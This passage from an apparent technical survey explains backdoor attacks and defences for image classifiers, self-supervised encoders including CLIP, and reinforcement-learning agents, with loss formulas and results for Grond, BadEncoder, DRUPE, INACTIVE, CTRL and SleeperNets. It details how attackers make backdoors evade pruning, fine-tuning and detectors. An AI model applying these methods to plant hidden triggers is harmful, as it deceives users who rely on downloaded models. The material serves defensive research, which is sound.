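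On a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, WaNet still had a success rate of 99.78% after CLP, and the input-aware attack had 84.49%. FT-SAM cut both below 1%. The larger images may not be why the attacks survived CLP, because Xu and colleagues also used a different network, InceptionNeXt. When they trained an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that had no special protection in the weights, its success rate after CLP was also high, at 96.57%.

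Removal results also depend on the experimental settings. According to *TARE* (2026), fine-tuning removed 11 of 11 backdoors in BackdoorBench's set-up but only 1 of 8 in another, where BadNets still succeeded 37% of the time. Even before any defence, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% when Tajalli and colleagues trained it with five random seeds. The exact percentages in the table would probably change in another laboratory, but the gap between WaNet's 1.55% and Blend's 62.04% is too large to attribute to such variation alone.

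### Why faint triggers leave conspicuous neurons

To find out why the backdoors were so easy to remove, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger. If a(x) is a channel's output for a clean image x, its trigger-activated change (TAC) is

TAC = average over clean images of ‖a(x) − a(T(x))‖

Suppose the trigger changes two values in the channel's output grid by 3 and 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. The length of this change is √(9 + 16) = 5, and averaging such lengths over many images gives the TAC. A user cannot compute the TAC without knowing the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but not as a defence.

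In the backdoored networks, a few of the 512 neurons in a late layer had far higher TAC values than the rest. For each of ten attacks, deleting the neurons above a suitable TAC threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Pruning works when it happens to remove these neurons, and fine-tuning works when it changes their weights.

Xu and colleagues suspect that faint triggers need such neurons more than visible ones do. If the trigger barely changes the pixels, something inside the network has to amplify the difference until it can override the content of the image. Tajalli and colleagues provide some support for this. Across 76 backdoored networks, the backdoor tended to be more conspicuous in the weights when the trigger changed the image less. The correlation was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.28 within each dataset.

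Faint triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because the input-aware attack's patterns are clearly visible and its backdoor was among the easiest to remove. Like WaNet and BppAttack, it trains the network on near-triggers, which the network must learn to ignore. To tell a trigger from a close imitation, the network may have to develop a few specialised neurons. If so, training on near-triggers protects these attacks from trigger inversion but also makes them easier to remove by pruning. The retest did not include versions trained without near-triggers, which could have settled the question.

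### How Grond works

Grond combines a trigger that needs little amplification with a training step that breaks up any conspicuous neurons. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. BppAttack's training computes a separate adversarial change for each image, but here a single faint pattern δ has to push all images towards the target label t. The attacker first trains an honest network h, the surrogate, and then looks for the δ that minimises

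average of ℓ(h(x + δ), t), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The attacker finds δ in small steps, as for an ordinary adversarial example, but uses a new batch of images at each step. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

A pattern found in this way contains features that a cleanly trained network already associates with the target class. The backdoor therefore only has to strengthen an existing tendency, whereas WaNet has to train the network to detect something new. The attacker adds δ to some training images of the target class without changing their labels. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this is half of the class's 5,000 images.

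The training step, Adversarial Backdoor Injection, applies a version of CLP to the attacker's own network. For each channel k, the attacker calculates σₖ, an upper bound on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. After every pass through the data, the attacker resets channel k if

σₖ > mean(σ) + u · std(σ)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the layer, and u = 3. Resetting a channel means replacing its weights with the average weights of all channels in the layer. Suppose the bounds in a layer have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5, and a channel with a bound of 4.2 loses its weights. If the bounds followed a normal distribution, fewer than one channel in 512 would cross the threshold by chance. Xu and colleagues first tried setting the weights to zero, as a defender would, but training then failed to converge.

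The next pass trains the backdoor into the network again. If the backdoor is then concentrated in a few strong channels, the attacker resets those too, so only a backdoor spread thinly over many channels can survive all 200 passes. The attacker in *Fine-Pruning* similarly anticipates the defender by pruning the network before training the backdoor into it, but does so only once, not after every pass.

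### What Grond withstood

On CIFAR-10, Grond had a clean accuracy of 93.43% and an attack success rate of 98.04%. The success rate averaged 91.71% after pruning and 93.44% after fine-tuning. The most effective of the nine defences was again FT-SAM, which reduced the success rate to 80.07%. With only 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the averages after pruning and fine-tuning were still 86.61% and 84.82%.

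AdvDoor is a useful comparison because Xu and colleagues gave it the same trigger and target class as Grond. FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's attack success rate to 1.23%. Xu and colleagues also ran a more direct test on InceptionNeXt, training Grond with and without the resetting step. After FT-SAM, Grond's attack success rate was 92.02% with the step and 2.37% without it.

On the ImageNet subset, Grond averaged 92.21% after FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP. On German traffic signs, it averaged 86.44%, with a low of 71.84% after FT-SAM, although ε was 16 for that dataset.

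Detection methods did little better than removal methods. None of the five network detectors ever flagged more than a quarter of the Grond networks. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 1 of 20 at 0.5%. IBD-PSC, which checks incoming images, detected every BadNets and Blend trigger but none of Grond's.

The researchers also tried defences aimed at Grond. First, they let a defender who knew the real trigger delete the neurons with the highest TAC values. This damaged clean accuracy because Grond's backdoor shares neurons with ordinary classification. Next, they added random noise to the weights of the normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell to 84.30% and the attack success rate rose to 99.74%. Finally, since the trigger is an adversarial perturbation, they tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist such perturbations.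 They conclude that this does not reduce the attack success rate, but it fell from 98.04% to 89.69% on ResNet18 and from 81.07% to 64.30% on DenseNet121.

These percentages may overstate what the backdoor contributes, because a universal adversarial perturbation can also mislead networks that have no backdoor. The results do not include the perturbation's success rate on a clean network. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the perturbation alone seems to achieve little, since Grond succeeded on 1.81% of triggered images when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned only 0.3% of the training images.

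### Where Grond fails

Grond's resistance varies with the network, and sometimes with the surrogate the attacker uses to compute the trigger. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Surrogate | No defence | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 95.31% | 78.42% | 14.53% | 92.68% |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.10% | 95.14% | 76.51% | 90.58% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | 95.62% | 23.88% | 48.14% | 88.94% |
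| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 81.07% | 16.91% | 54.76% | 71.29% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet18 | 91.83% | 2.17% | 91.67% | 3.82% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24% | 90.14% | 97.21% | 97.29% |

A matching surrogate solves the problem on VGG16 and InceptionNeXt, and an attacker who runs the training can always use one. It did not help on DenseNet121, where FT-SAM removed most of the backdoor with or without one.

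False labels can also weaken Grond. When triggered images from every class were relabelled to the target, its success rate was 100% before any defence, but at a poisoning rate of 5%, FT-SAM cut this to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that false labels interfere with what the network learns about ordinary images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, the success rate after FT-SAM was still 99.04%, so the number of relabelled images seems to matter more than relabelling itself.

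Tajalli and colleagues, whose team includes two of Grond's designers, compared Grond with nine other attacks and scored how conspicuous each was on a scale from 0 to 1. Grond scored 0.19 in the weights, the lowest of the ten, 0.33 in the latent representation and 0.42 in the image. Adap-Patch was less conspicuous in the latent representation and BppAttack in the image, but they scored 0.52 and 0.70 respectively in the weights. Grond's success rate was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.7% on CIFAR-100 and 60.2% on Imagenette, even at the higher of the two poisoning rates the team tried.

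The measurements also suggest a way to detect Grond. The highest amplification bound in any channel was 6.09 for the clean network and 3.60 for Grond on CIFAR-10, and 5.31 and 3.14 on Imagenette. Even a clean network evidently has some strong channels, and Grond's resetting step removes these as well. A user could therefore be suspicious of a network whose channels are too uniform. This would not always work, since the two values were almost equal on Tiny ImageNet, and an honest trainer might limit strong channels for other reasons.

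### Adding the resetting step to other attacks

Xu and colleagues added Adversarial Backdoor Injection to earlier attacks and tested the combinations against ANP. Adding it made BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend clearly more resistant but hardly helped WaNet, the input-aware attack or BppAttack. The researchers think the last three depend too heavily on prominent features to work without them.

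For visible triggers, the protection depends on the defence. One experiment kept Grond's training but replaced the trigger with a small picture of a car pasted into the image. With false labels, the attack success rate was 100% before and after CLP, but FT-SAM cut it to between 7% and 12%. Spreading the backdoor over many channels protects it against a method that deletes channels, but to survive one that can adjust all the weights, the attack apparently also needs a trigger that the network already tends to associate with the target class.

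The resetting step requires control of training, so the researchers also tried a substitute that a data poisoner could use. They added the trigger to images in all the other classes and kept the correct labels, much as Qi and colleagues did with their regularisation samples. This was meant to weaken the backdoor just enough that it would not form conspicuous neurons. With very few such images, the attack succeeded 90.78% of the time, but CLP cut this to 5.84%. With more of them, the attack stopped working even without a defence.

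### Training a backdoor to survive fine-tuning

An attacker can also protect a backdoor by finding weights that fine-tuning does not move the network away from. Liu and colleagues had left this possibility open when they proposed Fine-Pruning. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, approached it through continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Networks tend to forget what they learned before when they train on new data, so a network fine-tuned on clean images, which never trigger the backdoor, gradually forgets it.

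The attacker therefore divides the training into two tasks. The first teaches the network both ordinary classification and the backdoor, and looks for a flat minimum, a region where the loss stays low when the weights move slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation finds such regions by minimising the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights θ:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + e), where ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

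Here L is the training loss, e is a shift in the weights and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. FT-SAM uses the same optimiser to remove backdoors.

In the second task, the attacker simulates the defence by training on clean images only, with a learning rate one tenth as high. An extra loss term helps preserve the backdoor. One version of this term, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to each weight according to its importance for the first task. Because the network has already adapted to training on clean images, the gradients are small when the user later fine-tunes it on such images, and the weights hardly change.

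Pham and colleagues tested the two parts separately, using the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. NAD, one of the defences, fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher for the original.

| Training | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
| Flat minimum only | 100% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
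| Two tasks only | 99.99% | 40.52% | 80% | 6.13% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Searching for a flat minimum defeated FT-SAM but did almost nothing against the other two defences. The second task gave partial protection against those two and little against FT-SAM. Combining the two methods defeated all three defences, and clean accuracy was 92.09%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

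The rehearsal has to be gentle, or the network forgets the backdoor before anyone attacks it. When both tasks had the same learning rate and the extra loss term was left out, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.07%. The extra term kept it at 82.09% but lowered clean accuracy to 85.32%.

Protection was weaker on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. BadNets fell from 100% to 76.54% after fine-tuning at the higher learning rate and to 74.03% after NAD. Blend fell to 46.79% after FT-SAM. The main experiments tested fine-tuning rather than pruning, so they don't show whether the backdoor is still concentrated in a few conspicuous neurons. If it is, a user who pruned first might remove it easily.

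### Newer defences

In the retest on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, attackers beat all nine removal methods. It is less clear whether they also beat newer defences, because several have been evaluated mainly on older attacks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how a trigger would change the network's activations and uses the estimate to guide fine-tuning. Its six test attacks include WaNet, LIRA and the input-aware attack but not Grond. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests ten attacks, including WaNet and Narcissus but not Grond.

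This is common in the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that few tested against stealthy triggers or against attackers who knew the defence. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests under harder conditions, the defences performed substantially worse than originally reported.

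Detection remains harder than removal even for older attacks. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* addresses the problem that a class with very distinctive features can look like a backdoor's target. The method learns which features mark genuine members of each class and steers the search for a trigger away from them. On CIFAR-10, its best version cleared 96% of clean networks. It identified the backdoor and its target label in 88% of trials for WaNet, 84% for the input-aware attack and 36% for BppAttack, which had a lower poisoning rate. However, a user can remove all three backdoors without a detector by using FT-SAM, which lowers clean accuracy by less than three points.

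Grond could be difficult for this detector because its trigger is made of the features that the search avoids. The closest published test used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog". The detector was right in every trial when the pieces were up to 50% opaque, and in 90% of trials when they were 80% opaque. But those pieces were much easier to see than Grond's perturbation, and the networks had not gone through the resetting step.

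Spreading the backdoor across the weights may not protect it from two other defences, which do not look for a few conspicuous neurons. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) identifies the suspected target class and widens the gap between its score and that of its strongest competitor on clean images. A trigger that previously shifted the scores just enough to change the label may then fail. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, 2025) fine-tunes the network with a loss that penalises how activations move relative to the target class.

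A user can also fine-tune for longer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this always succeeds eventually because it amounts to training the network again. But that requires enough clean data and computing power to train a good network, and people who lack these are the most likely to rely on a network someone else trained.

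## BadEncoder: a backdoor in a model trained without labels

Someone with only a few labelled images can download an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of features, and train a small classifier on those vectors instead of training a large network from scratch. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) showed that a backdoor in the encoder passes to the classifiers that other people build on it, even if they train honestly on clean data.

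### Pre-training without labels

In self-supervised learning, the trainer uses unlabelled images. SimCLR, the method used in most of the BadEncoder experiments, makes two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The contrastive loss uses the two copies as positives and copies of other images as negatives. The trained encoder tends to give similar vectors to images with similar content, so a classifier needs few labelled examples to separate the classes.

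A backdoor is harder to define here, because the labels come from a classifier that does not exist yet. The attacker will not see its training data or influence its training, and can only choose the vector that triggered images receive. The attacker guesses a likely task, such as recognising traffic signs, picks a target class, and tries to give every triggered image a vector that a classifier for that task would assign to that class.

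The attack uses two sets of images. The reference inputs are pictures of the target class, such as a photograph of a stop sign from the web, and a single one can be enough. The shadow dataset consists of unlabelled images that the attacker uses to train the backdoor. An attacker who trained the original encoder can reuse its training images as the shadow dataset, while someone who tampers with a published encoder may have to use other pictures.

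### The three loss terms

Write f for the clean encoder, f′ for the copy that the attacker is changing, r for the reference input and s for cosine similarity. The attacker starts with f′ equal to f and minimises

L_trigger + λ₁ · L_reference + λ₂ · L_clean

where

- L_trigger = −average of s(f′(T(x)), f′(r)),
- L_reference = −s(f′(r), f(r)),
- L_clean = −average of s(f′(x), f(x)).

The averages run over the shadow dataset, and Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1.

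L_trigger makes the vectors of triggered images similar to the reference picture's vector. Because f′ produces both, training could move the reference picture's vector to a place that no classifier associates with stop signs. L_reference prevents this by keeping that vector close to its old value. L_clean does the same for the vectors of ordinary images, so that classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate.

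### From CIFAR-10 to traffic signs

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without their labels. The imagined victim wanted to classify German traffic signs, and the target class was the priority sign. The researchers took one picture of that sign from the internet, reused the CIFAR-10 images as the shadow dataset and chose a white 10 × 10 square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They then trained the encoder for another 200 passes with the three loss terms. CIFAR-10 has no traffic-sign class, so that one picture was almost the only link between the backdoor and the victim's task.

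BadEncoder simulated the victim by running labelled traffic signs, none of which carried the trigger, through the backdoored encoder and training a small network with two hidden layers on the resulting vectors. This classifier labelled 98.64% of triggered signs as priority signs, compared with 2.79% for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Accuracy on signs without the trigger was 82.27% with the backdoored encoder and 81.84% with the clean one.

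The shadow dataset did not have to resemble the encoder's training data. When it consisted of 10,000 photographs of food, the attack success rate was still 93.27% on traffic signs, though it fell to 84.80% on house numbers. One encoder can also hold several backdoors. With three squares of different colours as triggers, each for a different dataset, the attack succeeded on 93.35% of traffic signs and on all images in the other two datasets.

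Jia and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time to test what each contributed. They used STL10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with "truck" as the target class.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L_trigger | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L_reference | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L_clean | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L_clean, the encoder can satisfy the other two terms by giving every image the reference picture's old vector. The vectors of ordinary images then lack the differences a classifier needs. The attack also fails, because the weakened classifier mislabels the reference picture and gives the triggered images the same wrong label.

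The choice of reference picture matters for the same reason. Of three truck photographs from the internet, one gave an attack success rate of 99.73%. The others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the victim's classifier did not classify them as trucks. Using all three gave 99.24%. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's classifier cannot be sure which pictures it will classify correctly.

### Image-text encoders

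Jia and colleagues also put a backdoor into CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. A user can therefore classify images without labelled examples by encoding sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and choosing the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's.

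The attack changed only the image encoder. It used CIFAR-10 images as the shadow dataset and succeeded on at least 99.82% of triggered images in each of three datasets. Clean accuracy on STL10 fell from 94.60% to 92.80%. The drop may be larger here because the sentence vectors stay fixed, so the classifier cannot adapt to small shifts in the image vectors. On traffic signs, CLIP's accuracy was only about 30% with or without the backdoor.

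### The tight cluster and DRUPE

L_trigger leaves a conspicuous trace because it pulls the vectors of triggered images into a tight cluster. Suppose every triggered image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the reference picture, an angle of about 8 degrees. Any two triggered images are then at most about 16 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least 0.96, whatever they show. Images that really belong to one class usually vary more. The cluster also tends to lie away from the clean images, as Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *DSBA* when they plotted the vectors from a BadEncoder model.

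*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, a defence that exploits the concentration. It adapts trigger inversion to a model without labels by searching for a small patch that gives many clean images nearly the same vector. In the version that *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reproduces, the vectors must reach an average similarity of 0.99, and DECREE flags the encoder if the patch covers less than 10% of the image. BadEncoder's 10 × 10 square covers 9.8% of a CIFAR-10 image.

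Another defence, Beatrix, looks for incoming images with abnormal vectors. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a BadEncoder model trained on CIFAR-10. Beatrix caught 499 of 500 triggered images and wrongly flagged 24 of 500 clean ones.

Tao and colleagues designed DRUPE in 2024 to remove both signs. It keeps BadEncoder's basic aim and adds loss terms that move the triggered images into the distribution of clean ones and spread them over more of the target class. If it only moved them, they would still be unusually dense, and if it only spread them out, they would still lie away from the clean data. The added terms resemble the Wasserstein backdoor's penalty for classifiers, but DRUPE's attacker has to imitate a class in somebody else's future task.

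The extra terms reduce performance only slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DRUPE succeeded on an average of 96.89% of triggered images across six pairs of datasets. For the pair of CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it succeeded on 97.22%, with a clean accuracy of 80.35%. DRUPE's default trigger is still a visible patch.

### Why faint triggers fail, and how INACTIVE learns one

Zhang and colleagues replaced the patch in BadEncoder's training with faint triggers from attacks on classifiers, and the attack usually failed. WaNet's warp succeeded on only 10.93% of images on average, and two photographic colour filters on 25.90% and 21.46%.

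Zhang and colleagues blame these failures on the random alterations used in pre-training. An encoder that has learned to ignore changes of colour and cropping will also tend to ignore a trigger that resembles them. They prove that if an encoder gives exactly the same vector to all altered copies of an image, none of those alterations can serve as a trigger. The proof nearly restates its assumption, since a triggered image would have the same vector as the original. It also explains the failures only loosely, because BadEncoder's loss does not require the encoder to go on ignoring the alterations. Better evidence is that a network they trained to tell WaNet's images from SimCLR's altered copies struggled to do so.

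Their attack, INACTIVE, learns a trigger that avoids this overlap. A generator changes each image while the attacker minimises

L_stealth + α · L_separate + β · L_trigger

L_separate increases the differences in hue, saturation and brightness between triggered images and the copies that pre-training would produce. L_stealth limits how much a triggered image differs from the original, both in its pixels and in the features that a network extracts from it. These two terms conflict, so the generator must learn a colour change that people barely notice but that the encoder did not learn to ignore during pre-training. The attacker alternates between updating the generator and training the encoder with BadEncoder's three terms.

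INACTIVE averaged 99.09% attack success across the same six pairs of datasets. Clean accuracy averaged 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for clean encoders, but gains on house numbers offset losses elsewhere. For example, the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 lost 2.7 points on traffic signs. Beatrix detected none of the 500 triggered images this time, and DECREE needed patches covering 15% to 39% of the image, so it judged every encoder clean.

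DSBA combines a generator of this kind with a penalty aimed at the cluster. Wang and colleagues train the generator in an inner loop, to find a trigger for each image, and the encoder in an outer loop. The outer loss includes

λ_js · D_JS + λ_stat · (‖μ_c − μ_t‖² + ‖σ_c − σ_t‖²)

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the vectors, and c and t stand for clean and triggered. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the two distributions as a whole. Matching the means moves the cluster, and matching the spreads loosens it. If the clean values along some direction are 1, 2 and 3 and the triggered values are all 2, the means agree but the spreads do not, so the penalty remains. Wang and colleagues report higher attack success and better concealment than earlier attacks on five datasets.

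### Attacks that only poison the pre-training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an encoder without controlling the training. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) does this with CTRL, which alters 1% of the pre-training images. The attacker takes pictures of the target class and adds a faint repeating pattern that survives cropping and colour changes. The images have no labels to falsify, but the contrastive loss connects the pattern with the class because both appear in every copy of a poisoned image.

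Li and colleagues explain the connection with a simplified model. Suppose the vector of a poisoned image is a mixture of the class content x and the trigger r:

f(x with r) = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f(r)

Training tries to make two altered copies of this image similar. Multiplying their vectors, with a plus sign for the second copy, gives

(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

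The last part grows when the trigger's vector moves towards the class's. With α = 0.3, the three parts have weights of 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42, so training strongly rewards merging the two vectors. As Li and colleagues increased the pattern's strength in both training and use, attack success rose to 100% and then fell back to zero because the pattern obscured the class content.

CTRL's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.3% with the pre-training method SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was between 20.4% and 39.2%. INACTIVE, whose attacker controls the training, reached at least 99.99% on CIFAR-10 with all three methods.

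Control of training also lets the attacker choose a target class that the pre-training data does not contain. With an encoder trained on animals and vehicles, BadEncoder could make a classifier label triggered images "priority sign". CTRL instead ties its trigger to a class in the pre-training data. When the victim's task had different classes, Li and colleagues measured only whether the trigger caused mistakes. In one such test, it cut accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%, but the attacker could not freely choose the wrong label.

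However, poisoning hides the backdoor better. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that CTRL's triggered images overlapped with real images of the target class in the latent representation, instead of forming a separate cluster as triggered images do in a poisoned classifier. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, SCAn, a detector that looks for such clusters, caught 28% of CTRL's triggered images, compared with 63% of images with the same trigger pattern in a classifier. DRUPE and DSBA need extra loss terms to get a similar overlap.

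More recent poisoning attacks are stronger. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports gains in attack success of 1.2% to 45.9% on ImageNet-100. It also describes a defence that removes the backdoor by preventing the trigger and target from appearing together.

Captions make poisoning easier because an attacker can pair triggered images with text about the target, which acts much like a false label. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) used 500 such pairs to plant a backdoor in CLIP, and the model then classified 95.2% of triggered images as bananas.

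### What detectors find

A user can test either the classifier they have built or the encoder itself for a backdoor, but neither test worked well against BadEncoder at first. Neural Cleanse gave the three classifiers anomaly indices of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, all below the detection threshold of 2, though the traffic-sign classifier came close. MNTD was right 50% of the time on classifiers and 52% on encoders, where guessing would give 50%. Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD misses the classifiers because the classifiers themselves were trained without tampering.

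DRUPE is harder still for detectors that examine the classifier. MMBD, which searches for an input that gives one class the largest possible lead over the others, found the backdoor and its target in 1 of 25 trials (4%). *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* raised this to 15 of 25 (60%) by steering the search away from each class's genuine features. These trials covered only five traffic-sign classifiers, with five runs on each. On a separate set of clean traffic-sign classifiers, the improved method gave a false alarm in 14% of trials.

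DEFUSE checks individual images instead. Chen and colleagues fine-tune an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the suspect encoder's vectors. A clean picture of a dog should come back as some kind of dog, but a triggered one may come back as a banana or as nonsense. DEFUSE uses a second, trusted encoder to compare the original with the reconstruction, and flags the image if the similarity is too low. Comparing pixels would not work, because the vector preserves what the picture shows but loses most of the layout.

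The table compares DEFUSE with three other detectors. DBCL looks for unusual density among the vectors, and DEDE, like DEFUSE, reconstructs images but compares pixels. BadCLIP is an attack on CLIP in which the adversary controls training and uses adversarial noise as the trigger. The score summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

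| Attack | DECREE | DBCL | DEDE | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Poisoned captions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

DECREE scores low partly because its designers built it for a different task, judging whole encoders. DEFUSE's lead over DBCL on DRUPE is small.

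These scores are less impressive when triggers are rare. DEFUSE caught 80.2% of DRUPE's triggered images, and 84.7% of the images it flagged carried a trigger. If half the test images were triggered, as the scores for random guessing suggest, it must also have flagged about 14.5% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 images, 100 of them triggered, it would then catch 80 and wrongly reject more than 1,400 clean ones. When Chen and colleagues lowered the share of triggered data to 1%, almost all the defences failed. DEFUSE and DBCL still worked, but only against poisoned captions.

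An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise that makes the reconstruction resemble the original. This lowered another detection measure, on which guessing also scores 0.5, to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before the check brought it back up to 0.90.

All these tests examine an encoder with fixed weights, but users often fine-tune a downloaded encoder on their own data. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that this fine-tuning activates, so a user who tests the encoder only before fine-tuning may miss the backdoor.

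## SleeperNets: a backdoor taught through rewards

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. It isn't given correct answers that an attacker could falsify, so the attacker has to make the wrong action earn a reward.

At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as the current frames of a video game, chooses an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of each action in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps away counts only γᵏ times its size. The total the agent can expect from a state onwards is the state's value:

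V(s) = average of (r + γ · V(s′))

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the actions the policy may choose and the states that may follow. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

This creates a difficulty that attackers of image classifiers do not have. The bonus for a wrong action has to outweigh all the later reward the agent loses by taking it, whereas a classifier's loss on a triggered image depends only on that image and its label.

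### A fixed bonus in triggered states

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) described the first backdoor attack on such agents in *TrojDRL*. Their agents learned to play six Atari games from the screen, and the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner. On a small share of training steps, they added the patch to the agent's observation and replaced the reward with +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. They had scaled ordinary rewards to the same range, so the altered rewards did not look unusual.

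The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the learning algorithm reinforces an action according to how much better it turned out than the average action in that state. If every action in a triggered state received a reward of +1, the agent would learn that the state is good, but not which action to take.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two attackers. The weaker one had tampered only with the training environment, and could change observations and rewards but not actions. The stronger one, a dishonest trainer, could also overwrite the agent's actions, so that half of the triggered steps showed the target action and half showed a different one. Both succeeded, and altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make agents take the target action on at least 99% of triggered steps. When the trigger stayed on the screen in Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life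 after about 25 steps, compared with 723 for an agent without a backdoor. Without the trigger, they lasted as long as the ordinary agent.

Neural Cleanse recovered a patch close to the real trigger from a Breakout agent with one target action, although the paper's abstract calls existing defences ineffective. It failed on an untargeted version, in which the attacker rewards random actions, so the trigger leads to no particular action. Activation clustering also failed, because the agent had more than one ordinary reason for choosing the target action. The algorithm's two clusters separated those reasons, and the triggered states fell inside one of them.

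*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the share of altered steps to 0.003% by poisoning only the states in which the target action would do the most harm. To find these states, the attacker first trains a network in the victim's environment to estimate the value of every action, which requires much more access than TrojDRL does.

### Two environments where a fixed bonus fails

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that if the altered reward is +c for the target action and −c for any other, no fixed value of c works in every environment.

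In Rathbun and colleagues' first counterexample, the agent begins in a state called Start. The target action earns a reward of c and ends the episode. The other action earns −c but leads to a state called Survive, where the agent receives c on every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 0.9 × 10c = 9c. The other action therefore brings 8c in total, so the agent chooses it despite the bonus for the target action. Rathbun and colleagues calculate that this happens when γ is above 1/2, but their formula leaves the first reward in Survive undiscounted. Discounting it raises the threshold to 2/3, which is still far below the values most people use. The attacker could choose a larger c for this environment, but for every c there is another environment whose ordinary rewards outweigh it.

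In the second counterexample, the agent learns the backdoor but also changes its ordinary behaviour. A fast path to the finish passes through one state and a slow path through two, and the finish pays c. Each state on the way carries the trigger with probability β, the poisoning rate, and then offers the bonus. The two paths are worth

- fast: γβc + γ²c,
- slow: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c.

The slow path is better whenever γ > 1 − β. For example, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the slow path is worth 1.07c and the fast path 0.99c. The agent learns to take the detour to collect more bonuses, and a user who tests it may notice that it performs badly.

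A poisoning rate of 20% is unrealistic, and at 0.5% the detour is attractive only if the discount factor exceeds 0.995. With a bonus 20 times the reward at the finish, however, that threshold drops to 0.9. An attacker who raises the bonus to overcome the first problem can therefore run into the second.

### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets removes both problems by adjusting the reward to what happens next. In a triggered state, the theoretical version of the attack pays

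- 1 − γV(s′) for the target action,
- −γV(s′) for any other action.

When the learning algorithm works out the value of the triggered state, it adds γV(s′) back, and the two terms cancel:

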